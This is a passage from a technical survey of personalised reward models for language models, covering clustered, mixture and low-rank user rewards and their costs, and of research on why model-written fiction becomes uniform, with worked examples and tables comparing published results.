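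Suppose there are N users with n comparisons each. Park and colleagues bound each user's shortfall, which is how much less average reward they get from the learned policy than from the best one. Leaving out constants and a regularisation term, the shortfall is at most about

√( k·C/(N·n) + (k + log(N/δ))/n ).

C measures the complexity of the whole set of possible rewards, and δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. The part with N·n in the denominator is the error from learning the shared function, which data from all users help reduce. The rest is the error from learning a user's own weights, which only that user's data reduce.

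With 1,000 features, 1,000 users and k = 10, learning a separate linear reward for each user takes a million weights. A shared linear function takes 10,000 weights, plus 10 more for each user, for a total of 20,000, which is 50 times fewer.

Park and colleagues prove almost the same bound for a user who arrives after the developer has learned ψ. They also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than a multiple of √(k/n). Halving that limit takes four times as many comparisons from the user, however much data the developer has from other people.

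The bounds assume that real rewards have this form and that users' weights vary in all k directions. Without that variety, Park and colleagues can prove only a weaker bound, which doesn't improve as more users join.

### Clusters

Clustering gives everyone in a group the same reward. The developer chooses K reward functions to maximise

the sum over users of [the largest, over k = 1 to K, of the log-likelihood of that user's choices under r_k].

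Each person therefore counts towards whichever reward best explains their choices. *MaxMin-RLHF* solves a problem of this kind, using data that records which annotator made each choice. Park and colleagues also propose a version without separate reward functions. It keeps K policies and repeatedly samples users at random, assigns each sampled user to the policy with the lowest DPO loss on that user's choices, and trains each policy a little further on the sampled users assigned to it.

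A new user joins the cluster that best explains their first few choices. Suppose the plain and ornate camps are equally common, and members of each choose their own style 80% of the time. A new user from one of these camps is then placed in the right one with probability 90% after three comparisons and 94% after five. When v, the value of a second choice, is 0.6, guessing the user's camp after three comparisons easily beats using the moderate opening. When v is 0.95, guessing is still slightly worse after five.

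The main weakness of clustering is that it ignores differences between members of the same cluster. If the developer fits only a plain cluster and an ornate cluster, readers who prefer the moderate opening M have to be assigned to one of them. Park and colleagues' bound for clustering includes a term for these differences, and collecting more comparisons per user won't remove that term. The rest of the bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for personal weights, so halving it takes 16 times the data instead of four times. However, Park and colleagues attribute the slower rate mainly to their proof, which has to cover every possible assignment of users to clusters, so the rate isn't good evidence that clustering learns this slowly.

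Clustering users works best when their tastes fall into a few distinct types and the developer can support only a few policies. It works less well when tastes vary continuously.

### Mixtures that depend on the prompt

The same reader may want plain prose in a thriller and ornate prose in a ghost story, so a fixed cluster may suit them only some of the time. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, let the mixture depend on the prompt:

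share who prefer y to y′ = w_1(x)·σ(r_1(x, y) − r_1(x, y′)) + … + w_K(x)·σ(r_K(x, y) − r_K(x, y′)).

A small network called a router maps the prompt x to weights w_k(x), which are non-negative and add up to 1. Each r_k is a single linear layer on top of a frozen 3-billion-parameter reward model.

The first stage of training uses comparisons without user identifiers, so the components need not correspond to types of people. In the second stage, the router also receives text about what the user wants. For each labelled comparison, the method multiplies each component's weight by a power of the probability that component gave to the actual choice, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The router learns to predict these updated weights from the text. A new user therefore describes what they want instead of providing a set of choices.

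Shen and colleagues used 50 comparisons with descriptions for each criterion, such as clarity or humour. They tested on HelpSteer2 and on RPR, a dataset in which each comparison has a stated criterion. The table gives average accuracy across criteria.

| Training data | Test data | Single reward | Mixture with fixed weights | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 76.3% | 76.0% | 78.3% |
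| RPR | RPR | 65.9% | 78.4% | 82.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% |
| Preference-700K | RPR | 80.0% | 79.0% | 81.1% |

Much of the 16-point gain on RPR comes from the training data. Shen and colleagues left out pairs on which all the criteria agreed and mixed the remaining comparisons together, so the single reward learned from contradictory answers with no label showing which criterion each one used. When the methods were trained on Preference-700K, a large general dataset, the single reward did much better on RPR and MiCRo's lead fell to about one point.

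The average also hides losses on the criteria that matter most for fiction. When trained on RPR, MiCRo was less accurate than the single reward on creativity (63% against 68%) and storytelling (75% against 84%). Shen and colleagues suggest that noisy or inconsistent descriptions explain the weaker results. They also acknowledge that some descriptions were synthetic and that real users often don't state their intentions.

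A single Bradley–Terry reward provably has an unavoidable error when the population is a mixture of groups, and the proven lower bound on that error rises as the groups' rewards diverge. But a mixture of rewards doesn't automatically predict better. In the three-openings example, the pooled reward already predicts every split exactly, so a mixture can improve on it only with information about the reader.

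### Sparse reward experts

Reweighting the components can change the prediction for two responses only if the components give them different reward gaps. MiCRo's training makes equal gaps more likely, because a penalty pushes the router towards equal weights.

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, kept the same basic architecture, in which the components are called experts, and changed the training objective. When the trained model scores a response, its reward is

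r(x, y) = w_1(x)·r_1(x, y) + … + w_K(x)·r_K(x, y).

The objective rewards the router for using few experts on each prompt but all experts about equally across prompts. It also penalises correlations between different experts' reward gaps.

Wang and colleagues trained five experts on comparisons from academic, professional, cooking and fiction discussions, without giving the model the category labels. They labelled each expert by the most common category among the prompts where it received the most weight. On held-out prompts, 84.8% of each sparse expert's 50 highest-weighted examples belonged to its category, compared with 60.8% for an ordinary mixture and 50.3% for MiCRo. For example, the cooking expert received 88% of the weight on a question about resting crushed garlic. However, the sparse model's overall accuracy was slightly lower, at 70.2%, compared with 72.9% for the ordinary mixture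 and 70.7% for a single reward.

The sparse experts were also easier to adapt. On RPR, updating the router with 50 examples improved accuracy by 25.8 points, compared with 9.6 points for the same architecture without the new penalties. These gains partly depend on each model's starting accuracy. The experts in the four-category test also specialised by subject, which is useful when a person's needs change with the task. It's less clear that they would help when two readers disagree about the same story.

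### Personal weights on shared reward functions

For readers who disagree about the same story, each person needs their own weights. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, learn B shared reward functions and give user i the reward

r_i(x, y) = w_i1·R_1(x, y) + … + w_iB·R_B(x, y).

In LoRe, the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Training adjusts the reward functions and everyone's weights together to minimise the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged within each user so that prolific annotators don't dominate. For a new user, the developer fits only the weights, as in Freedman's juries, which use rewards of the same form.

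Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use nearly the same design as LoRe but allow weights of any size and sign. They note that PReF, a method from Shenfeld and colleagues, has the same architecture as their model. With non-negative weights, a function that rewards a trait can't be used to penalise it, so LoRe needs one function that favours plain prose and another that favours ornate prose. Barreto and colleagues' model can use a single ornament feature, with a positive weight for some readers and a negative weight for others.

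#### A new reader, step by step

Two shared functions are enough to reproduce every ranking in the three-openings example.

| Opening | R_1 (favours plain prose) | R_2 (favours ornate prose) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain (P) | 2 | 0 |
| Moderate (M) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Ornate (O) | 0 | 2 |

Suppose a reader puts weight w on R_1 and 1 − w on R_2. The reader's rewards for the three openings are then 2w for P, 1.2 for M and 2(1 − w) for O. Readers with w above 0.6 rank the openings P, M, O, and those with w below 0.4 rank them O, M, P. Readers with w between 0.4 and 0.6 rank M first.

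A new reader compares a plain opening with an ornate one for five different stories and picks the plain one four times. Suppose the scores for each pair match those of P and O. The reward gap in favour of the plain opening is then 2w − 2(1 − w) = 4w − 2, and the best-fitting w satisfies

σ(4w − 2) = 4/5.

This gives 4w − 2 = ln 4 ≈ 1.386, so w ≈ 0.85. The reader's estimated rewards are 1.69 for P, 1.2 for M and 0.31 for O. If the base policy gives each opening a probability of one third and b is 2, the best policy for this reader produces P 70% of the time, M 26% and O 4%.

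With only five comparisons, the standard error of w is roughly 0.28, so large that a value one standard error lower would put M first. If the reader made 30 comparisons and picked the plain opening 24 times, the estimate would be the same, but the standard error would fall to about 0.11. Even a value two standard errors lower would still put P first.

If the reader had picked the plain opening all five times, LoRe would have set w to 1, its upper limit. Without limits on the weights, the fit would keep improving as the reward gap grew, so a few consistent answers would produce extremely large weights. The developer can prevent this by penalizing weights that differ from the average user's, which works like the combined estimate in the normal model.

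#### How many people and how many comparisons

Barreto and colleagues analyse how to divide the annotation budget between m people who each make n comparisons. They bound the difference between a model's loss on the training data and its loss on the whole population. For large m, the bound is approximately

√( 2 ln(2/δ) · (W/n + V)/m ).

W is the average variance of the loss within a person's comparisons, V is the variance of the average loss between people, and δ is again the chance that the bound fails. Collecting more comparisons per person reduces only the part that contains W, while adding people reduces both parts. If W is ten times V, the bound for 1,000 people making 10 comparisons each is less than half the bound for 100 people making 100 each, although both total 10,000 comparisons.

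Barreto and colleagues' bound is smallest when every comparison comes from a different person, but a developer who wants user-level rewards shouldn't use only one comparison per person. Ge and colleagues showed that, for linear rewards, one ordinary comparison per person isn't enough to learn how much tastes vary. The bound describes how reliably the training loss measures a model's quality, but it doesn't guarantee that the data can distinguish one user from another.

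One test of this design used invented users who each liked or disliked 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs. The model learned its own features from these users' choices. After seeing ten comparisons from each of 500 new users, it predicted their other choices with about 70% accuracy. Refitting the last layer of a pooled reward model to the same ten comparisons did not improve its predictions, probably because pooled training had not kept the features on which users differed. Developers may therefore need annotator identifiers when they train the shared functions as well as when they fit the weights.

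Barreto and colleagues also gave the ten comparisons to two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but neither predicted the users' other choices better than chance. People rarely choose by counting adverbs, though, so the result may not hold for more natural tastes.

Another experiment used published reward models in place of users. The model trained on all but one of them, then adapted to the last with 50 comparisons, and it matched or beat the pooled reward in most cases. The researchers had first removed pairs on which at most two reward models disagreed with the majority, so the test provides little evidence about ordinary prompts where most people agree.

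### Latent user variables

Fitting weights is a small calculation, but it has to be repeated for each newcomer. Poddar and colleagues (2024) avoid this in variational preference learning, or VPL. As Bose and colleagues describe it, an encoder network reads a user's past choices D_i and outputs a list of numbers z_i, which then becomes an input to the reward:

z_i = Q(D_i), r_i(x, y) = R(e(x, y), z_i).

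Here e(x, y) is a pretrained representation of the prompt and response. Training adds noise to z_i so that the reward function learns to handle values between those of the training users. The reward can depend on z_i in more complicated ways than a weighted sum allows.

More flexible methods usually require more data. Bose and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, say that flexible methods need a lot of data from each user and adapt poorly to new users. Barreto and colleagues tried to reproduce Poddar and colleagues' test on users already in the training data. Their own model reached 61.6% accuracy, essentially the same as the 61.5% reported for VPL. They point out that Poddar and colleagues hadn't tested VPL on new users.

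*EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate a user's lasting traits from the circumstances of a particular choice. An encoder turns the user's choices into vectors, and the method replaces each vector with the nearest code in a codebook shared by all users. Somebody who wants brief answers both at work and when shopping might get the same code from both settings. The reward model then combines the user's codes with the current prompt. Zhang and colleagues report better results than several rival methods, including VPL and LoRe, especially when the new situation differed from the earlier ones.

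### Ideal points

Some people want a moderate amount of a quality instead of as much or as little as possible. Suppose responses P, M and O have ornament values of 0, 1 and 2. A reward equal to a weight times ornament can rank P or O first, but never M alone. An ideal-point model gives each user a preferred position and scores responses by how close they are to it, so a user whose ideal is 1 ranks M first.

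PAL, a method by Chen and colleagues (2024), builds each user's ideal point from a few shared prototypes. In the notation of Bose and colleagues, the model measures

‖f(e(x, y)) − f(Q·w_i)‖²,

where the columns of Q are the prototypes, w_i contains the user's weights on them and f is a learned function. A smaller distance means a better response. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so a new user's ideal lies somewhere between the prototypes before f transforms it.

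Ideal-point models differ less from shared reward functions than they seem to. The negative squared distance between a single feature t and an ideal c is −t² + 2ct − c². The last term doesn't depend on the response, so a weighted sum of t² and t, with weights of −1 and 2c, gives the same ranking. Shared functions can therefore represent a taste for a moderate amount of a feature if they include suitable curves, such as t². Bose and colleagues also note that a second version of PAL, in which the ideal point depends on the prompt, is a special case of their own reward formula.

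### Fixed attributes with weights from the user

The developer can instead choose the shared functions in advance, such as rewards for brevity, humour and formality. The user's reward is again a weighted sum, but every part has a name. A new user can set the weights with sliders instead of comparing responses. Named parts also make the system easy to inspect and correct.

Rewarded soups, introduced in the opening section, and personalized soups (Jang et al., 2023) extend this idea to the policy. The developer trains one policy for each attribute, then averages the policies' parameters using the user's weights.

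Bose and colleagues observe that these methods assume the developer already has the right rewards and that users can supply the weights. Both assumptions are reasonable for length and formality, but much less so for fiction, where readers may not be able to say what they like. A sensible compromise is to start with named attributes and add a few learned reward functions if users' choices show lasting differences that the attributes don't explain. Barreto and colleagues note that their design makes it easy to combine the two.

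### Which differences between users help learning

Shared functions can only capture differences that appear in the data. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) tries to state exactly which differences matter. User i's reward is λ_i · φ(x, y), where φ contains J shared features and λ_i contains the user's weights. In each round, a user picks from several responses sampled from the current policy. The learner then refits the features and weights to all the choices so far and updates the policy. The learner's regret is the true reward that users lose because it ranks the wrong response first.

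The simpler version of Kang's condition requires users' weights to cover every direction in the feature space. Let

G = average over users of λ_i λ_iᵀ.

For any direction v, vᵀGv is the average of (λ_i · v)². The condition is that this is positive for every v except zero.

For example, suppose the features are ornament and pace. Half the users have weights (1, 0) and half have (−1, 0), so they disagree completely about ornament and don't care about pace. Despite this disagreement, the condition fails because vᵀGv is zero for v = (0, 1). If half of each group cared only about pace, the condition would hold.

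Kang's full condition is weaker, because it covers only errors that change the best response. Let p be the true model and q a rival with different features, and let g(x, y) be the difference between their features after subtracting each feature's average under the base policy. The average of gᵀGg measures how much the difference in features alters users' rewards. The condition is

lim inf as s → 0 of [ inf average(gᵀGg) ] > 0,

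where the infimum covers every possible true model p and every rival q whose weights for each user are within s of the true ones and whose recommendations cost users at least ε on average. In words, if wrong features would lead to worse recommendations, the change in users' rewards must be large enough to show up in their choices.

Kang proves that when the diversity condition holds, a simple learner's total regret stays below a fixed limit, however many rounds follow. When the condition fails, regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds for a broad class of learners. Kang concludes that this kind of diversity is necessary and sufficient for efficient learning.

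The proofs assume a fixed, finite set of users, choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model or its version for longer lists, and a closed and bounded set of continuous reward models that includes the true one. They also assume that, for almost every user and prompt, the best response beats all others by at least a fixed amount. That is a strong assumption for text, where changing a comma can produce a near tie. Kang defends it as a way of ignoring differences too small to notice.

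These assumptions also seem to undermine the claim that diversity is necessary. If a rival model has almost the right weights, and its errors in the features barely change anyone's reward, then its rewards are almost correct for every user. Because the best response's reward always exceeds the others by a fixed amount, the rival must recommend the same responses as the true model, so users can't lose ε by following it. The condition therefore appears to hold automatically, which would leave no cases for the lower bound to cover. In addition, Kang's theorem for comparisons collected in advance does not assume diversity.

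Diversity of taste among the original users matters more clearly for people who join later. In the example with ornament and pace, the original users lose nothing if the model measures pace badly. But a newcomer who loves a fast plot will get poor recommendations, because no weight on a badly measured feature can express that taste. Park and colleagues' bound for new users assumes varied weights for this reason. A developer should therefore recruit annotators whose tastes differ in many ways, since adding more people who disagree only about ornament won't improve how the model measures pace.

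Kang's evidence comes entirely from simulations. The main one had ten users, ten features and 400,000 rounds, with one run for each of three sampling settings. Total regret levelled off in all three runs, rising by less than 1% in the second half. In the run that settled soonest, the last mistake came after 102,781 rounds, or about 10,000 choices per user, far more than any real reader would make. All the simulations met the diversity condition, so they couldn't show what happens when it fails.

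### Serving the result

A personal reward only scores responses, so the developer still needs a way to produce responses that suit the user. The simplest option is to train a separate policy for each group. Each answer takes the same compute as before, but the developer must train and store a model for every group. A model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, so ten groups need 140 gigabytes. A million users with a model each would need 14 million gigabytes, so full policies suit groups better than individuals.

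Small adapters reduce the storage. An adapter leaves the main model unchanged and adds a product of two thin matrices to some of the model's large matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 parameters, 0.4% of the matrix's 16.8 million. If every large matrix had such an adapter, each user would need about 55 megabytes. The developer would still have to train each adapter and keep the right one in memory while the model answers.

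Guided decoding personalises the response while the model writes it. Bose and colleagues cite earlier work in which B policies, one for each reward function, can serve any set of weights. The formula for the best policy shows why this is possible. If policy π_j is the best one for reward R_j, and a user's weights add up to 1, then the best policy for that user is proportional to

π_1(y|x)^(w_1) × … × π_B(y|x)^(w_B).

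Combining the policies' probabilities is exact for whole responses if all the policies start from the same base policy with the same b. In practice, the system combines them one word or part of a word at a time, which is an approximation, and it has to run all B models for every answer. Averaging the models' parameters, as the soups do, requires running only one model, but the averaged model is not guaranteed to match the best policy for the weighted reward.

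The developer can also sample several responses and pick the one that scores highest under the user's reward, which needs no extra policy training. The shared functions score each response once, and a new user's score is a weighted sum of those results. Barreto and colleagues tested this with up to 40 responses per prompt, from two models. Simulated users preferred the response picked with their own reward over the one picked with the pooled reward more often than the reverse, and the advantage grew with the number of responses.

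The table compares what each option requires for a million users, with a 7-billion-parameter model and ten groups or shared functions. It leaves out the reward model.

| Method | Policy training | Work for each answer | Approximate storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy for each group | 10 full runs | One response | 140 GB |
| Adapter for each user | A million small runs | One response, plus loading the adapter | 55,000 GB |
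| Guided decoding with shared policies | 10 full runs | One response from 10 models at once | 140 GB |
| Choosing among 40 samples | None | 40 responses and 40 scores | 14 GB |

Choosing among samples is the easiest way to try personalisation, but it can only find responses that the policy already produces. If the base policy writes plain, moderate and ornate openings equally often, four samples include a plain one 80% of the time. After training on the pooled reward with b = 10, the policy writes a plain opening only 1.7% of the time. Even a set of 40 samples would then have less than a 50% chance of including a plain opening, so a reader who loves plain prose would usually get the moderate opening, however accurately the system had learned their taste.

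## Why model-written fiction becomes uniform

A writer who asks ten times for the opening of a story usually wants ten different openings, but a model trained on a reward that matches the writer's taste perfectly may return the same one every time. Suppose the writer values the plain opening at 1, the moderate one at 0.6 and the ornate one at 0, and the developer uses these values as the reward. If the base policy gives each opening a probability of one third and b is 10, the best policy produces the plain opening 98% of the time, and there is an 83% chance that all ten requests return it. A more accurate user-level reward wouldn't help, because each response is scored on its own and the tenth plain opening gets the same reward as the first.

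### How a small difference in score takes over

The pooled reward in the three-openings example has the same effect, although it scores the moderate opening M only 0.405 above the other two. If the base policy gives all three equal probabilities, the best policy gives M a share of

1.5^b / (1.5^b + 2).

The last column of the table gives the effective number of openings for each set of shares, which is the number of equally common openings that would be just as varied. This number is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the shares.

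| b | Share of M | Chance that ten requests all return M | Effective number of openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | Under 0.1% | 3.0 |
| 1 | 43% | Under 0.1% | 2.9 |
| 5 | 79% | 10% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 97% | 71% | 1.2 |

If the three rewards were equal, the shares would stay at one third however large b was. Strong optimisation therefore changes the shares only if the rewards differ, but a tiny difference is enough because the shares depend only on the product of b and the reward gap. A gap a tenth as large with b ten times higher also gives M 97%. A developer who looks only at the outputs can't tell whether the reward exaggerates a slight preference or training optimises too strongly.

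When a reward model scores one good response above another, the gap may not reflect a preference. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended prompts. Reward models' scores correlated less with the average ratings among responses of similar quality than across the whole set. Some of that drop is inevitable, since correlations shrink when the range of quality narrows. It still suggests that reward models rank good responses partly arbitrarily, and strong training amplifies an arbitrary ranking as readily as one that reflects real preferences.

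Equal rewards don't guarantee variety either, because they preserve a base policy that is already narrow. Developers usually create the base policy in two stages. They pretrain a model to predict vast amounts of text, then train it to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). This narrowness can therefore come from the pretraining text or the example answers, before any reward is involved.

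Annotators' taste can make a narrow base policy narrower. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, cite a 2025 paper by Zhang and others (not the group behind *EpiPersona*), which argues that annotators systematically prefer familiar text. Suppose this preference adds a · log π₀(y|x) to the reward of each response, where a measures how much annotators favour what the base policy already finds likely. The best policy is then proportional to

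π₀(y|x)^(1 + a·b) · exp(b · r(x, y)),

where r is the reward without the bias. With a = 0.3 and b = 10, the exponent on π₀ is 4. If M starts at 50% and the other two at 25% each, and r is the same for all three, M ends at 89%. More annotators won't fix this if they all share the bias, and neither will a separate reward for each group.

### How similar the outputs are

Jiang and colleagues also measured how much models repeat themselves and each other. They sampled 50 responses from every model to each of 100 open-ended prompts taken from real conversations. They tested more than 70 models and report 25 in detail. An embedding model turned each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the cosine similarity between two lists is close to 1 when the responses are very alike. In 79% of model-prompt pairs, the average similarity between the model's own responses was above 0.8.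 Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

These similarities are hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared them with pairs of responses to different prompts, which score about 0.1, though a revised version of their paper describes this as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) builds a stricter baseline from the original study's responses by comparing responses to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on the method used to identify different ideas, and 20% to 32% of the pairs were above 0.8. Same-prompt pairs in the original study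 exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. So models do converge, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question in the same register.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is the prompt for a metaphor about time, where responses appeared to form two clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each response compared time to. Rivers appeared in 90% of the responses from 43 of the original models, thieves in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%, which is even more concentrated than two clusters. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and people have been comparing it to a river since Heraclitus. Neither study shows how varied human answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

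*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) does compare models with people, but on a much simpler task. Parikh asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories, usually eight times each. When asked for a tree, the models answered oak 95% of the time. In 18 of the 20 categories that also appear in published collections of human answers, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's. Word frequency in ordinary text doesn't explain this. Choosing among the models' answers in proportion to word frequency would give the favourite an average share of 12%, but its actual share was 63%. A one-word answer has no plot or voice, though, so the census provides little evidence about how varied a whole story would be.

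### Where the variety disappears

Robert Kirk and colleagues (not the team behind *Personalisation within bounds*) found in 2024 that RLHF makes outputs less varied than SFT does. Newer studies can track the loss of variety across training stages because some developers of open models publish a copy of the model after each stage. SFT comes first, then DPO on preference data, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks something definite, such as the answer to a sum.

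In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed three versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the average distance between the responses' embeddings. The Think version was trained in SFT on reasoning traces from two other models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and was trained on a broader mix of sources. RL-Zero skipped SFT and DPO. The table shows how much of the pretrained model's diversity remained after each stage.

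| Version | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | 93% |

In Think, SFT caused the entire net loss of variety. In Instruct, the stages after SFT caused 28 of the 66 percentage points lost, mostly through DPO. The two versions end up almost equally uniform, so the choice of example answers affected when the variety disappeared more than how much was left. Reward training may still have contributed indirectly to the loss at SFT, because the models that wrote the example answers had been through it themselves.

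RL-Zero's rewards didn't cover creative writing, so its high figure doesn't show that reward training is harmless to fiction. On story prompts it kept nearly all the pretrained model's variety, but a language-model judge preferred its stories to the pretrained model's only about half the time. The judge preferred Think's and Instruct's stories more than 97% of the time, but those stories were much more alike. By an entropy-based count, 16 of them were as varied as about 2.6 completely different stories, compared with 6.9 for the pretrained model.

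Li and colleagues studied fiction in more detail, using four stages of OLMo 32B. They gave each model the first 40%, 60%, 80% or 90% of a published story and sampled five continuations. They used 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 by writers in guided workshops and 100 from a self-publishing site. The table shows the results for the *New Yorker* stories. "Unevenness" is the standard deviation of the jumps in topic from one sentence to the next, divided by their mean, so it is high when a story dwells on one thing and then suddenly changes direction.

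| Measure | Human | Pretrained | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic jumps | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Variance in style across stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Variance among continuations of one story (pretrained = 1) | – | 1 | 0.83 | 0.37–0.43 | 0.37–0.43 |

The last row is closest to the case of the writer who asks ten times. Roughly 70% of the loss there came after SFT, much more than in Karouzos and colleagues' results. The middle row is harder to interpret because it compares one model with hundreds of authors. In that row, the pretrained model's style also varied six times as much as that of the human stories, so the pretrained model is not an ideal to return to.

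The trained models also wrote in much the same way whatever they were continuing. Human stories from the three sources differed widely in style, but after RLVR the largest difference between sources had fallen by more than 90%. Conflict appeared in about 20% of the human sentences from *The New Yorker*, 47% of the pretrained model's and 7.5% of the final model's. This drop may be partly specific to OLMo. Training also reduced the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity in three other model families, but only to between 33% and 39%, close to the human figure of 41%. OLMo's share fell to about 20%. Li and colleagues didn't test whether readers notice any of these changes.

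Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, look for the cause earlier still, in pretraining. They first measured similarity after each later training stage in four models from the Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 families, using the prompts from *Artificial Hivemind*. For most prompts, average similarity was already above 0.7 after SFT, and later stages raised it only a little. This is weak evidence of convergence, because Schaeffer and colleagues found about the same similarity for pairs with different ideas. The comparison also leaves out the pretrained models, so it can't show whether SFT caused the similarity.

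Their experiments with metaphors are more informative. They fine-tuned a pretrained Llama model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which used the five test topics or the comparisons they expected for them. The fine-tuned model still had a clear favourite comparison for four of the five topics. Adding one example of the favourite for each topic raised its share to between 48% and 92%. One example of an implausible comparison, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect, but five to seven copies did. Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT reveals and amplifies convergence but doesn't introduce it. That conclusion is slightly too strong, given the effect of the repeated copies.

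Given only the prompt "Here is a metaphor about time", the pretrained Llama model compared time to things ranging from rubber bands to worms. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. Two other pretrained models given the same opening compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of their metaphors. Pretrained models can therefore write in both a varied and a narrow way, and sounding like an assistant brings out the narrow one. It is unclear where they learned to write narrowly, since recent pretraining text may include the output of earlier assistants.

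Much of the disagreement about which training stage makes fiction uniform comes from how researchers set up their comparisons. Comparing RLHF with SFT can't show what SFT has already removed. Including the pretrained model helps, but the results then depend on how it is prompted. Li and colleagues gave theirs bare story text but gave the later models a chat instruction, so their comparison of the pretrained and SFT models mixes the effect of SFT with that of the prompt. Results also depend on the measure. Parikh matched exact words and found the largest drop in diversity at SFT in three open training pipelines, but cites work by Liu that attributes repetition within a model to preference training. For stories, Karouzos and colleagues cite Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), who found the steepest drop at DPO. Li and colleagues also cite Hamilton and Mimno (2026), who traced the recurring names,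 settings and professions in model-written stories to preference data rather than pretraining text.

The reward is therefore a substantial cause of uniform fiction, but not the only one. Its share of the effect ranges from almost nothing in Think to more than two thirds in Li and colleagues' repeated continuations. A developer who replaced the pooled reward with several, and changed nothing else, would still start with only the variety that remained after SFT.

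### Which differences count

A model can vary its wording and still tell the same story. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests on story prompts, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 during training, while the distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Xu and colleagues (2025), cited by Dhingra, found that stories with different wording kept reusing the same plot elements.

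In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) argue that which differences between responses should count depends on the task. They define two responses as functionally different if a user would see a meaningful difference between them, and they sort tasks into eight categories.

| Task | Example | Difference that counts |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Name the largest Spanish-speaking country | None |
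| Several correct answers | Name any Spanish-speaking country | A different correct answer |
| Random choice | Roll an imaginary die | A different random result |
| Problem with a checkable solution | Count the divisors of 196 | A different method |
| Open-ended problem or design | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | A different approach |
| Encyclopaedic question | Explain why Isaac Newton is famous | A different factual perspective |
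| Creative writing | Tell a riddle | Different creative elements, such as plot, genre or point of view |
| Advice or opinion | Suggest a Mother's Day gift | A different view |

Correct proofs of a theorem can differ in method, and correct answers to a factual question can differ in wording, but they must reach the same conclusion. Some loss of diversity is therefore just the loss of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from real narrowing by looking only at correct responses. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the lost diversity remained lost among correct responses, so most of it was real narrowing. On one programming test, the figure was under 10%. This method doesn't work for fiction because stories can't be marked correct or incorrect.

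Jain and colleagues tested how well different measures match people's judgements. Eleven people labelled 105 pairs of responses as the same or meaningfully different, without seeing the categories. When language-model judges were given the differences that count for each task, their judgements correlated with the majority label at 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for embeddings and 0.63 for vocabulary. A second group of eleven saw the relevant definition and gave much the same labels as the first.

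They then sampled five responses per prompt from five models. On questions with one correct answer, high temperatures (which make sampling more random) and general requests for diversity produced about two different answers on average, so at least one was wrong. When the instruction named the kind of difference that suited the task, the three commercial models kept to one answer. On mathematics problems, such specific instructions produced two or three methods, while general requests for diversity produced no real variety of method.

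Jain and colleagues' results also suggest that more variety need not mean lower quality. For GPT-4o, sampling methods that made the vocabulary more varied led to much lower scores from a reward model. But when they measured variety by task and scored quality with a checklist written for each prompt, the drop in quality nearly disappeared. The test favours their method somewhat, because the instructions asked for the same differences that the judges later counted. Still, if a general-purpose reward model gives lower scores to unusual responses that a checklist accepts, training a policy on that reward model will make the policy more conventional.

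The case for the new measure is weaker for fiction. The three judges' correlations with people on creative writing were 0.67, 0.74 and 0.87, on average no better than the 0.79 for embeddings. Each category had only 15 pairs, too few to rank the measures. People also agreed less about creative writing than about any other category, with 74% of labels matching compared with at least 85% elsewhere, so two readers may disagree about how many different openings there are in the same set of ten.

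## Rewarding variety among outputs

A developer can give a writer ten different openings while keeping a single quality reward, by changing the prompt, optimising less strongly, or rewarding responses for differing from the rest of a batch. Several rewards cost more to train and run, and are necessary mainly when readers' tastes conflict.

### Asking for variety

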